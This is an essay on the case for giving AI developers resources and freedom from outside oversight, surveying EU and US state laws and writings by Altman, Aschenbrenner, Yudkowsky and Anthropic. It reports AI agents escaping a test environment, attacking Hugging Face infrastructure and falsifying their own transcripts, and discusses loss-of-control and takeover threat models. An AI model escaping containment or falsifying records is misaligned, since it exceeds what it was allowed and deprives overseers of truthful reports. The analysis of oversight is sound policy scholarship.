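# The Argument for Giving AI Developers Resources and Freedom from Oversight to Prevent Catastrophe, and the Charge That It Justifies Unaccountable Power

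## AI developers, catastrophic risk and the powers of an overseer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day. Some people who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe argue that careful developers should therefore have vast resources and the freedom to build and deploy AI without outside permission or inspection. Critics answer that this fear serves to justify power that nobody can check. The strong form of the argument is that preventing catastrophe requires unlimited resources and no external oversight. The weak form is that careful developers should have large resources, and oversight light or flexible enough not to stop them. Both forms depend on what outsiders can make these companies do. As of December 2026, outsiders have more power over them than a year earlier, but much less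 than the length of the statutes suggests.

### Why so few companies qualify

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many uses. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

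A university or a start-up without very rich backers cannot afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to do it. Ten thousand such chips would need almost four months, and longer in practice because chips always sit idle some of the time. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the developer must also pay for the building, the electricity, the engineers and the many experiments behind every model it releases. As an indication of the sums involved, New York lawmakers are now considering a bill that would extend the state's law to any developer that spent over $1 billion on its models in three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

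### The catastrophes at issue

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several ways this could happen: a system may pursue a badly specified objective to an extreme, its goals may drift as its surroundings change, or it may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It may also appear to be under control when it is not. In a small, non-catastrophic case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that some 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools)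 joined the attack, and that some falsified their own transcripts.

An AI model that does what it is told could still contribute to mass killing by helping a user who wants to kill many people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The worry is that such a group could do more harm with expert help. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. This is better evidence of how quickly AI can design such weapons than of the danger of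 an attack, because making and spreading a chemical weapon takes much more than a design.

Seizure of power means that people use AI to gain control over others, who can then neither resist nor remove them. Researchers disagree about how to classify this risk. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as malicious use, carried out through censorship and mass surveillance. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put the concentration of power among "systemic" risks, which can build up without any single actor planning them. Under either classification, the risk is hard to reconcile with the case for giving developers latitude. A careful developer might plausibly protect the public from a terrorist or a runaway system, but the developer itself, or a government with privileged access to its models, could be the one seizing power.

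Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never recover. California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI, sets a far lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An argument for extraordinary powers based on the risk of extinction does not automatically apply to harms near SB 53's threshold, so it helps to ask which a speaker means.

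### Four powers, and what accountability adds

External oversight means that a body outside the company has one or more of four powers. The power to be informed requires the company to hand over documents or report accidents. The power to inspect lets the body's own staff or experts it chooses test the model, instead of trusting the company's description. The power to block lets the body stop a release or order a model off the market. The power to punish lets it penalize the company afterwards, usually with a fine.

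The more of these powers an overseer holds, and the earlier it can use them, the less latitude the developer has. This gives only a rough scale for judging any proposal, because an overseer can hold one power without another. A state may be able to fine a company for a late report about a model that no official has any right to examine. An overseer that can block but not inspect must base its decisions on what the company chooses to measure.

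Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. People often confuse it with transparency, and the Hugging Face breach shows the difference. OpenAI published an account of what its agents had done, which was transparent and useful. Under SB 53, however, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. Even when an incident does qualify, LawAI notes, nothing in the statute authorises the state's Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. That office could read OpenAI's account like anybody else, but SB 53 gave it no means of sending the account back with questions. (Other Californian agencies have general investigative powers, which LawAI considers too little for the purpose.)

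### The European Union

The European Commission holds all four powers under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model, if necessary through independent experts and with access to the source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

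Under *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The overseer is itself accountable to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase any such fine.

Even so, the Act leaves developers a good deal of freedom. No company needs the Commission's approval before it releases a model, and the Commission has been slow to escalate, partly by design. Companies had to comply from August 2025, but the enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission's explanation, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for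 cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's AI agent escapes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information, which are the mildest of its powers. Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work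 by 2030.

The Act is harder to apply to models that a company has not yet put on sale in the EU, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Companies may well contest that reading in court.

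The reporting duty has a similar gap. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical property. The Commission's wider reading, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches, is not binding. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some built to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may have read the definition narrowly and in good faith, but the AI Office still learned less than it might have, and its power to be informed is weak if the company decides which incidents count as serious.

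### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore entitles California to information and lets it seek modest penalties, but doesn't let it test a model or stop one. The reporting duty covers only models above the 10^26 threshold, and LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below that threshold that outperform today's frontier models. Executive Order N-9-26 has directed state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one in July.

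New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and 24 hours to warn a competent authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. EU law is least certain about internal use, so New York may end up with a stronger power than the EU to obtain information from developers.

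The New York law is weaker in other respects. None of the main duties that the National Law Review lists requires a developer to let a state inspector examine its model. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, can seek these penalties when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. Making a company's promises enforceable is a real change, although the company still decides what to promise.

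New York also has a power to block, at least on paper. The statute's disclosure section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers must file and pay a fee, but the state does not have to find the model safe. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), published by Public.Law, sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees, a small sum for a business with over $500 million in revenue. The bill now before New York lawmakers would raise the main penalties to as much as $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, and add yearly outside audits.

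Illinois has already passed SB 315, which adds independent compliance audits to duties like those in California and New York and also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This moves Illinois some way towards inspection, though an auditor who checks whether a company has met its obligations does a narrower job than an evaluator who tests the model for danger.

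### The federal gap

The United States still has no general federal statute on frontier AI. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and the sponsors of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, have not yet agreed on its terms.

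Most of what the federal executive has done about oversight of AI developers concerns the states' powers over them. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The state laws remain on the books. To stop the release of a dangerous model, a federal official would have to find the authority in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

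## What the argument says and who has made it

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, has summarized the argument as a critic of it. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she described two factions that believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. One faction expects AGI to bring utopia, and the other expects it to destroy humanity. Hao said both think AGI is possible and coming soon, and therefore want to control it themselves and "not democratize it".

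Hao interviewed many current and former OpenAI employees, and her account explains why people who disagree about whether AI will save the world or end it have worked at the same company on the same models. But she describes motives, and in rather broad terms. A developer can want to build AGI itself without objecting to inspection, just as a surgeon who insists on doing an operation may be happy for the hospital to review the results. Many people who expect extinction want nobody, including themselves, to build AGI.

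Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that no one should be in control. In an April 2026 blog post quoted by Euronews (2026), he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This answers only part of Hao's charge, because millions of people can use ChatGPT without having any say in how OpenAI trains its successor.

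### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and could do so soon.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever any single developer decides.
3. The world is therefore safer if a careful developer builds it first.
4. Being first takes vast resources.
5. Outside control would slow the careful developer down, push it towards the wrong precautions or expose its secrets.
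6. The careful developer will restrain itself.

If the danger and the race are real and winning is expensive, that supports giving developers money, chips and electricity, but not freedom from oversight. The case for that freedom depends on the claims that outside control does harm and that developers will restrain themselves, which get much less attention than the danger does.

Advocates usually begin their case for the danger with how far AI could surpass people. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that human brains could not grow much larger because a much wider birth canal would make it harder to walk. Developers, however, can often give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. The essay concludes that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. This is a reason to expect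 very capable AI, but to expect catastrophe, one must also believe that such systems will be hard to control or that the people in control of them will do something terrible.

How soon AGI might arrive is a separate question. In 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, according to *[Linkpost] "Governance of superintelligence" by OpenAI*. That cautious claim is enough to justify preparing, but it is a weaker reason to give up safeguards that would be worth having if AGI took thirty years.

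Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has bluntly defended the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that we can't just "decide not to build AGI", because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. For now, though, only a handful of very rich companies can afford to train a frontier model. Stopping everyone should be easier today than in ten years, when better methods may have made the same training run cheap. The claim is therefore a prediction that governments will not act while they still can.

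The strong form of the argument needs an extreme version of the last two premises. Every kind of outside control, however well designed, would have to do more harm than good, and self-restraint would have to replace all of it. The weak form needs only the claim that some kinds of control are slow, clumsy or leaky enough to make things worse. This is much easier to believe, and executives in most regulated industries would say the same of their own regulators. The argument fails when a speaker defends the weak form and then asks for an exemption that only the strong form could justify.

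### What the developers asked for

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains several of the premises in mild form. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and believed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

OpenAI responded to that fear by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This was a serious concession, because OpenAI had accepted in writing that the careful developer who ought to win might be somebody else.

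OpenAI would nevertheless have judged for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was. The Charter named no outsider who could tell the company when to stop and assist. It did declare a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning a duty to put humanity's interests first, but this did not make OpenAI accountable, because nobody in particular could enforce it. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew, which would leave outsiders knowing less. In April 2026 the company issued new principles without the promise to stop and assist, Euronews reported.

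Altman went much further towards outside oversight in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that OpenAI should keep building because society would adapt better to a series of gradually stronger models than to one sudden leap. Releasing them would give people time to see the benefits and problems, and governments time to write regulation while the stakes were fairly low. He added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

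In the same post, Altman said it was important that companies like his "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". He thought they might at some point need independent review before they began training, and that the most advanced might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, public consultation on major decisions, and insight for major governments into training runs above a certain size.

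Altman clearly accepted two of the four powers an overseer can have, the power to be informed and, through the audits, a kind of inspection. He was vaguer about the power to block, because he wanted standards for stopping a training run but did not say who would enforce them. He did not mention punishment. Even so, he was asking for more oversight than any American law then required.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* is suspicious of the post and compares OpenAI to an oil company that plans to keep pumping as usual and behave admirably at some indefinite later date. Even an honest company might keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never came, because it could go on pumping in the meantime. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, who named specific measures. But he thought some of the most important ones might be needed "at some point," and a company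 can put that off for a very long time.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, said in its 2024 founding statement that it would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company also said that it would avoid the distraction of product cycles and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

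The statement is a short recruiting notice that does not mention outside oversight, and its silence is little evidence that the founders think good engineers with patient investors don't need it. But their plan would make oversight harder. Altman's series of releases lets outsiders find problems in weaker models before stronger ones arrive. They would not have that chance if a company released nothing until it had built a superintelligence.

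Such a company could also avoid much of the law. New York's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which a company with no product would not reach even if it spent billions of its investors' money. Commercial pressure can make a developer careless, as the founders feared, but a company that avoids it by having no product also has no customers, who are among the few outsiders able to notice when something is wrong.

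### A government in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares the fear and the urgency but does not trust the companies. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called it "an insane proposition" that the United States would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He thought individual chief executives might gain the power to overthrow the government. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of AGI project, the leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

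Aschenbrenner wanted enormous resources. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of the series, he projected that by about 2030 a single group of data centres for training AI could cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He estimated that world investment in AI would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. By his figures, that would equal about 3% of American GDP, compared with peaks of 0.4% each for the atomic bomb and moon landing programmes. He suspected, however, that $100 billion or less would buy enough computing power for AGI.

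He also wanted a "broad deregulatory agenda" for the rules on environmental reviews, power lines, utilities and land that slow the construction of power plants and data centres. People who live near the power plants might object, but faster building permits do not make an AI developer less accountable for its models. Somebody could favour all of these exemptions and still want an inspector inside each AI company.

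Aschenbrenner came closer to the argument for latitude when he discussed regulating AI itself. He thought regulation might suit a world in which AI developed slowly, but not an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly build better ones. During one, the people in charge might get ambiguous safety test results in the same week as news that China had stolen their model, and have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He compared this to fighting a war, and thought careful evaluations and a bureaucracy writing safety standards would be inadequate.

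He proposed instead a chain of command inside a state that already had courts, a constitution and generals who could refuse illegal orders. Congress would have to be involved, partly to provide checks and balances. He noted that Congress and even the vice-president had not known about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and suggested that this time the Senate confirm the key officials.

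Aschenbrenner accepts much oversight of the companies but far less of the government that would take charge of them. A regulator can punish a company because the regulator does not own it. Once the state runs the project, the officials responsible for its safety and those responsible for its speed work for the same president. Congress and the courts could still object, if they learned what was happening in a secure facility where the situation changed every week. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident the government would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

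*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later proposal for a national effort, gives this difficulty more weight. It calls for "robust oversight" and democratic accountability, with safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The project would be as large as anything Aschenbrenner imagined, but the proposal is far from the strong form of the argument.

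The takeover has not happened so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. He found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined were fulfilled or on course, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and democratic countries had not formed a coalition, although some of the deadlines had yet to pass. Private companies therefore still control the most advanced models, an outcome Aschenbrenner considered insane.

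### Acting alone to end the race

Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act" comes closest to the strong form. A pivotal act is an action that upsets the game board in humanity's favour, so that a good future becomes certain or at least far more likely. In practice, people who use the term usually imagine that the first team with a controllable AGI will use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Yudkowsky's stock example is a swarm of self-replicating machines, too small to see, that melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else. (GPUs are the chips on which companies train AI.)

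He offered this as an example of a sufficiently powerful act, not as a plan. He thought it would require the AI's builders to get too many details right, and that the act he would prefer was also politically unacceptable at present. The political problem matters most for oversight. If a team asked a legislature for permission to destroy the world's chips, it would be refused, and the government would quite possibly send soldiers to stop it, so a pivotal act of this kind works only if nobody with the power to block it finds out in time.

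Some people in Yudkowsky's circle have concluded, sometimes jokingly and sometimes not, that the best way to prevent extinction is to help a well-meaning team carry out a "pivotal act" by forcibly shutting down every other AGI project. Planning such an act might start a war. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes how a government would react to a foreign company approaching AGI. The government would expect to lose its own power whether or not the company could control the AI, so it would have strong reasons to steal the technology or destroy it.

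Defenders of the idea reply that the alternatives are fantasies. Governments have not managed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and such a ban ought to be far easier than controlling AGI. This is a fair point about governments, but it doesn't show that a private team acting in secret would do better. The team would need an AI powerful enough to overrule every state on Earth and reliable enough to do so without a mistake, and it would have to trust its own judgment that it had built one.

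Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act describes what a victory would look like, and he has not nominated OpenAI or anyone else to carry it out, so even this is not a defence of zero oversight for existing companies. None of the five texts usually cited for the argument (OpenAI's Charter, Altman's 2023 post, the founding statement of Safe Superintelligence Inc., *Situational Awareness* and Yudkowsky's writing on pivotal acts) defends unlimited resources combined with no oversight. Critics use that phrase to describe where they think the argument leads, and they may be right.

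### Safety advocates who want a halt or binding rules

Yudkowsky himself later called for strict limits on AI developers. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he urged governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer farms that carry them out. He said they should cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods improve. They should also track every GPU sold and make no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it.

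A year earlier he had written that humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a single company that stops achieves little while others can still buy chips. That is why he wants governments to control the chips. His proposal would give overseers more power than any existing law does, including the power to block a model before anyone trains it. It also carries a risk of war, which he openly accepts because he thinks the alternative is extinction.

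Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also doubt that self-restraint will save anyone. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe meeting policymakers in Washington who believe that the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. These impressions come from their own meetings and favour their side of the debate, but they suggest one way a company could sincerely intend to be careful and still leave the hardest decisions to somebody else.

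Keep The Future Human also objects to the idea of a careful winner, arguing that even an excellent developer would be dangerous to everyone else. Nobody knows how to make a very advanced AI either fully obedient or truly concerned for people, so being first would not give the winner control. If somebody did solve that problem, a few companies that do not answer to the public could become more powerful than nation states.

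Other researchers who take the danger seriously want rules instead of a halt. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend safety regulation and legal liability for the developers of general-purpose AI. They worry about competition between companies as much as anyone who wants to free developers from oversight, but they see it as a reason to regulate all the companies at once.

How great someone thinks the danger is therefore does little to determine whether they accept the argument. Yudkowsky is more frightened than Altman and wants far more outside control. The disagreement is about whether a careful developer can make AGI safe at all, and whether governments can stop the careless ones. Two people who put the same probability on catastrophe can therefore reach different conclusions. One who trusts a careful developer to make AGI safe, but doubts that governments can stop the others, will be drawn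 towards giving developers latitude, while one who thinks no developer can make it safe, but that governments can stop them, will want a halt.

### Latitude for growth and national advantage

Developers also ask for freedom for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Hao describes two appearances Altman made before the Senate. During the Biden administration, he welcomed regulation, but when senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment, he steered them towards rogue AI systems that did not yet exist. During the Trump administration, he asked for a "light-touch" approach so that the United States could beat China, and objected to the burden of complying with fifty sets of state rules.

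Soon afterwards the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate later struck out. Hao thinks the timing was no coincidence, but she says she has not reported on how the provision got into the bill. Her evidence of Altman's influence is the timing and the similarity between his language and that of the senators who supported the provision. It is better established that Altman changed his argument, from citing the danger of rogue AI as a reason to regulate future models to citing competition with China as a reason to regulate lightly.

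A useful test is to ask whether the developer would still want the same thing if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. A company that wants cheaper electricity or a single national rulebook would want it just as much if its models were harmless. There may be good reasons to grant such requests, but preventing catastrophe is not one of them. If a company really wants freedom for the sake of safety, using that freedom should sometimes cost it money, for example when it spends three extra months on tests and loses customers to a rival.

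The test works less well when one investment serves several purposes. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) lists building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy among the company's main goals. OpenAI believes it needs AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The same systems would also help it build and sell more powerful models. Outsiders can't tell from the size of a data centre how much of the work inside it concerns safety. To find out, an inspector would have to look at how the company divides its computing power, so a developer that asks for resources in the name of safety has given outsiders a reason to inspect it.

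National advantage is harder still to separate from safety, because some people believe that safety depends on it. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that American leadership was the only path to safe AGI, and that the United States therefore could not simply pause. He also accused the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to progress as fast as possible, of denying the risks altogether. If he is right about them, their case for freedom is not a version of this argument, because it does not rest on preventing a catastrophe.

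*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes the link between safety and national victory. It uses the work of Nathan Sears, a scholar of existential threats, to distinguish between treating a threat as a danger to the nation and treating it as a danger to humanity. Treating it as a danger to the nation invites military force and deterrence. Sears argued that twentieth-century governments failed to eliminate existential threats because this national view prevailed. Aschenbrenner presented his account as a forecast, but *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that telling a government it must win a race makes the race more likely.

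A forecast can influence events and still be correct, and China's government would presumably want advanced AI whatever Aschenbrenner wrote. But the objection shows why the reason for granting developers latitude matters. An agreement in which both countries slow down counts as a success if the goal is to protect humanity, but may look like a defeat if the goal is for America to stay ahead.

### The missing step

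Even if the premises about danger, competition and resources are all correct, it does not follow that oversight makes a catastrophe more likely. Oversight might slow the careful developer and let a careless one overtake it, but it might also make the careful developer safer. Advocates seldom give the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger.

An example with invented figures shows what they would have to estimate. Suppose a careful lab is certain to build AGI first if nobody reviews its work, and its AGI would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside review would find some of the lab's mistakes and cut the risk to 7%. But the review would take time, and a less careful rival might build AGI first. The rival's AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

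Let *q* be the chance that the delay lets the rival win. The total risk with the review is then:

0.07 × (1 − *q*) + 0.20 × *q* = 0.07 + 0.13 × *q*

Without the review, the risk is 10%. The review lowers the risk if 0.13 × *q* is less than 0.03, so *q*, the chance that the rival wins given the delay, must be below about 23%. If *q* is 10%, the total risk with the review is 8.3% and the review is worth having. If *q* is 40%, the total risk is 12.2% and the lab was right to object.

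The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change. In every row below, the careful lab's risk without review is 10%.

| Invented case | Careful lab's risk after review | Rival's risk | Review helps if the rival's chance of winning stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7% | 20% | 23% |
| The review finds very little | 9.5% | 20% | 5% |
| The rival is reckless | 7% | 60% | 6% |
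| The rival is almost as careful | 7% | 12% | 60% |
| The review covers the rival too, and cuts its risk from 20% to 14% | 7% | 14% | 43% |

A developer that opposes review is a poor judge of how reckless its rivals are and how useful reviewers are. It will naturally think its rivals reckless and reviewers useless, and on those assumptions even a small delay is too dangerous. Every company in a race can believe it is the careful one, but at least some of them must be wrong. The case for rules that apply to everybody is also stronger than the last row suggests, because a review that delays the rival too makes it less likely that the rival will overtake.

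The original example assumes that the careful lab would certainly win without review, which no real company can claim. If the rival already had a 30% chance of winning, the review would help as long as it added less than about 16 percentage points to that chance. This margin is smaller than in the original example because the review can improve the careful lab's AGI only if that lab wins. On the other hand, the example assumes that the lab's owners are trustworthy. If they might use AGI to seize power, the risk without review is higher than the lab's own safety tests would suggest, and an outsider might be better placed than an employee to reduce it.

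Whatever the true figures are, the strong form is especially hard to defend when oversight causes no delay. A company can send a regulator its test results on the day it releases a model, without delaying the release. If that gives the rival no help, *q* is zero, and any reduction in the careful lab's risk is a gain. An opponent of even this much oversight would have to argue that the regulator will leak the results to the rival, or that its advice will make the lab's work more dangerous.

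## Resources: does safety research require building the most capable models?

The argument's fourth premise is that being first takes vast resources. OpenAI was making that case in March 2019, when it had around 100 employees and almost nothing to sell, and was focusing on research before commercial products. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. To raise the money, it created a company controlled by the original non-profit and let the first investors earn up to 100 times what they put in.

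That is a good reason to think that building AGI is expensive, but a weaker reason to think that making it safe is. OpenAI listed safety as one of its three areas of work, alongside capabilities and policy, and did not say how it would divide the billions among them. Someone who accepted the whole argument could still ask why a person worried about AGI should build it instead of studying it.

### The frontier-access argument

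Four years later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) answered that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and that the people who study them therefore need such models.

It gave four reasons. First, the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and would be hard to work on without such a system. Second, some safety methods do not work on small models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Third, researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow, because they will have to rely on it in larger models than today's. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from them.

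Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. A lab can therefore study a model before putting it on sale, but if it never sold the model, it would struggle to pay for the next one.

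*The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, makes that work depend largely on access to frontier technology. It lists several ways to lose that access, including a shortage of computing power and a botched training run. In February 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a more political reason for staying at the frontier. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he doubted that Anthropic would have "any real credibility" on risk if it stopped training frontier models while others continued. But credibility does not always require training frontier models. Jacob Coxon drew responses from lawmakers of both parties by resigning from Anthropic and warning about it, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), although having worked there presumably helped.

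In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment because they could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight.

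This gives the frontier-access argument only limited support. If the models of 2023 taught researchers so little, then the main benefit of building them was to reach the models of 2026, which a company with no interest in safety would also have wanted. And researchers who can now learn a lot from existing models do not urgently need more capable ones. Amodei draws a similar conclusion. He wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

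He may also underestimate how much safety researchers can learn from small models. By 2023, Anthropic's researchers had found a mechanism in small language models that seemed to drive much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt. They also planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, because these models are too weak to do much damage with them.

### Access, computing power and ownership

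The frontier-access argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that safety researchers need access to frontier models, the second is that they need a great deal of computing power, and the third is that their employer has to build the models. Only the third would justify having a careful developer, because a university with good access and enough chips would meet the other two needs.

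In a footnote to *Core Views*, Anthropic argued that access through an API, the connection customers use to send requests to a model, is not enough for safety research. Researchers also need to look inside models, train them further and reward them for good behaviour, and Anthropic wrote that it had to develop models internally to do this. It was right that the usual kind of API access is too limited. This work requires a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and enough chips to experiment on them. But researchers don't have to train the model themselves, because anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model.

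Companies usually keep the weights of their most capable commercial models secret, with good reason, since a thief could remove the safeguards. But a company that points out that outsiders cannot do the research is describing a result of its own decision to withhold the weights. It could let selected outsiders work on its premises, as banks do with some of their supervisors.

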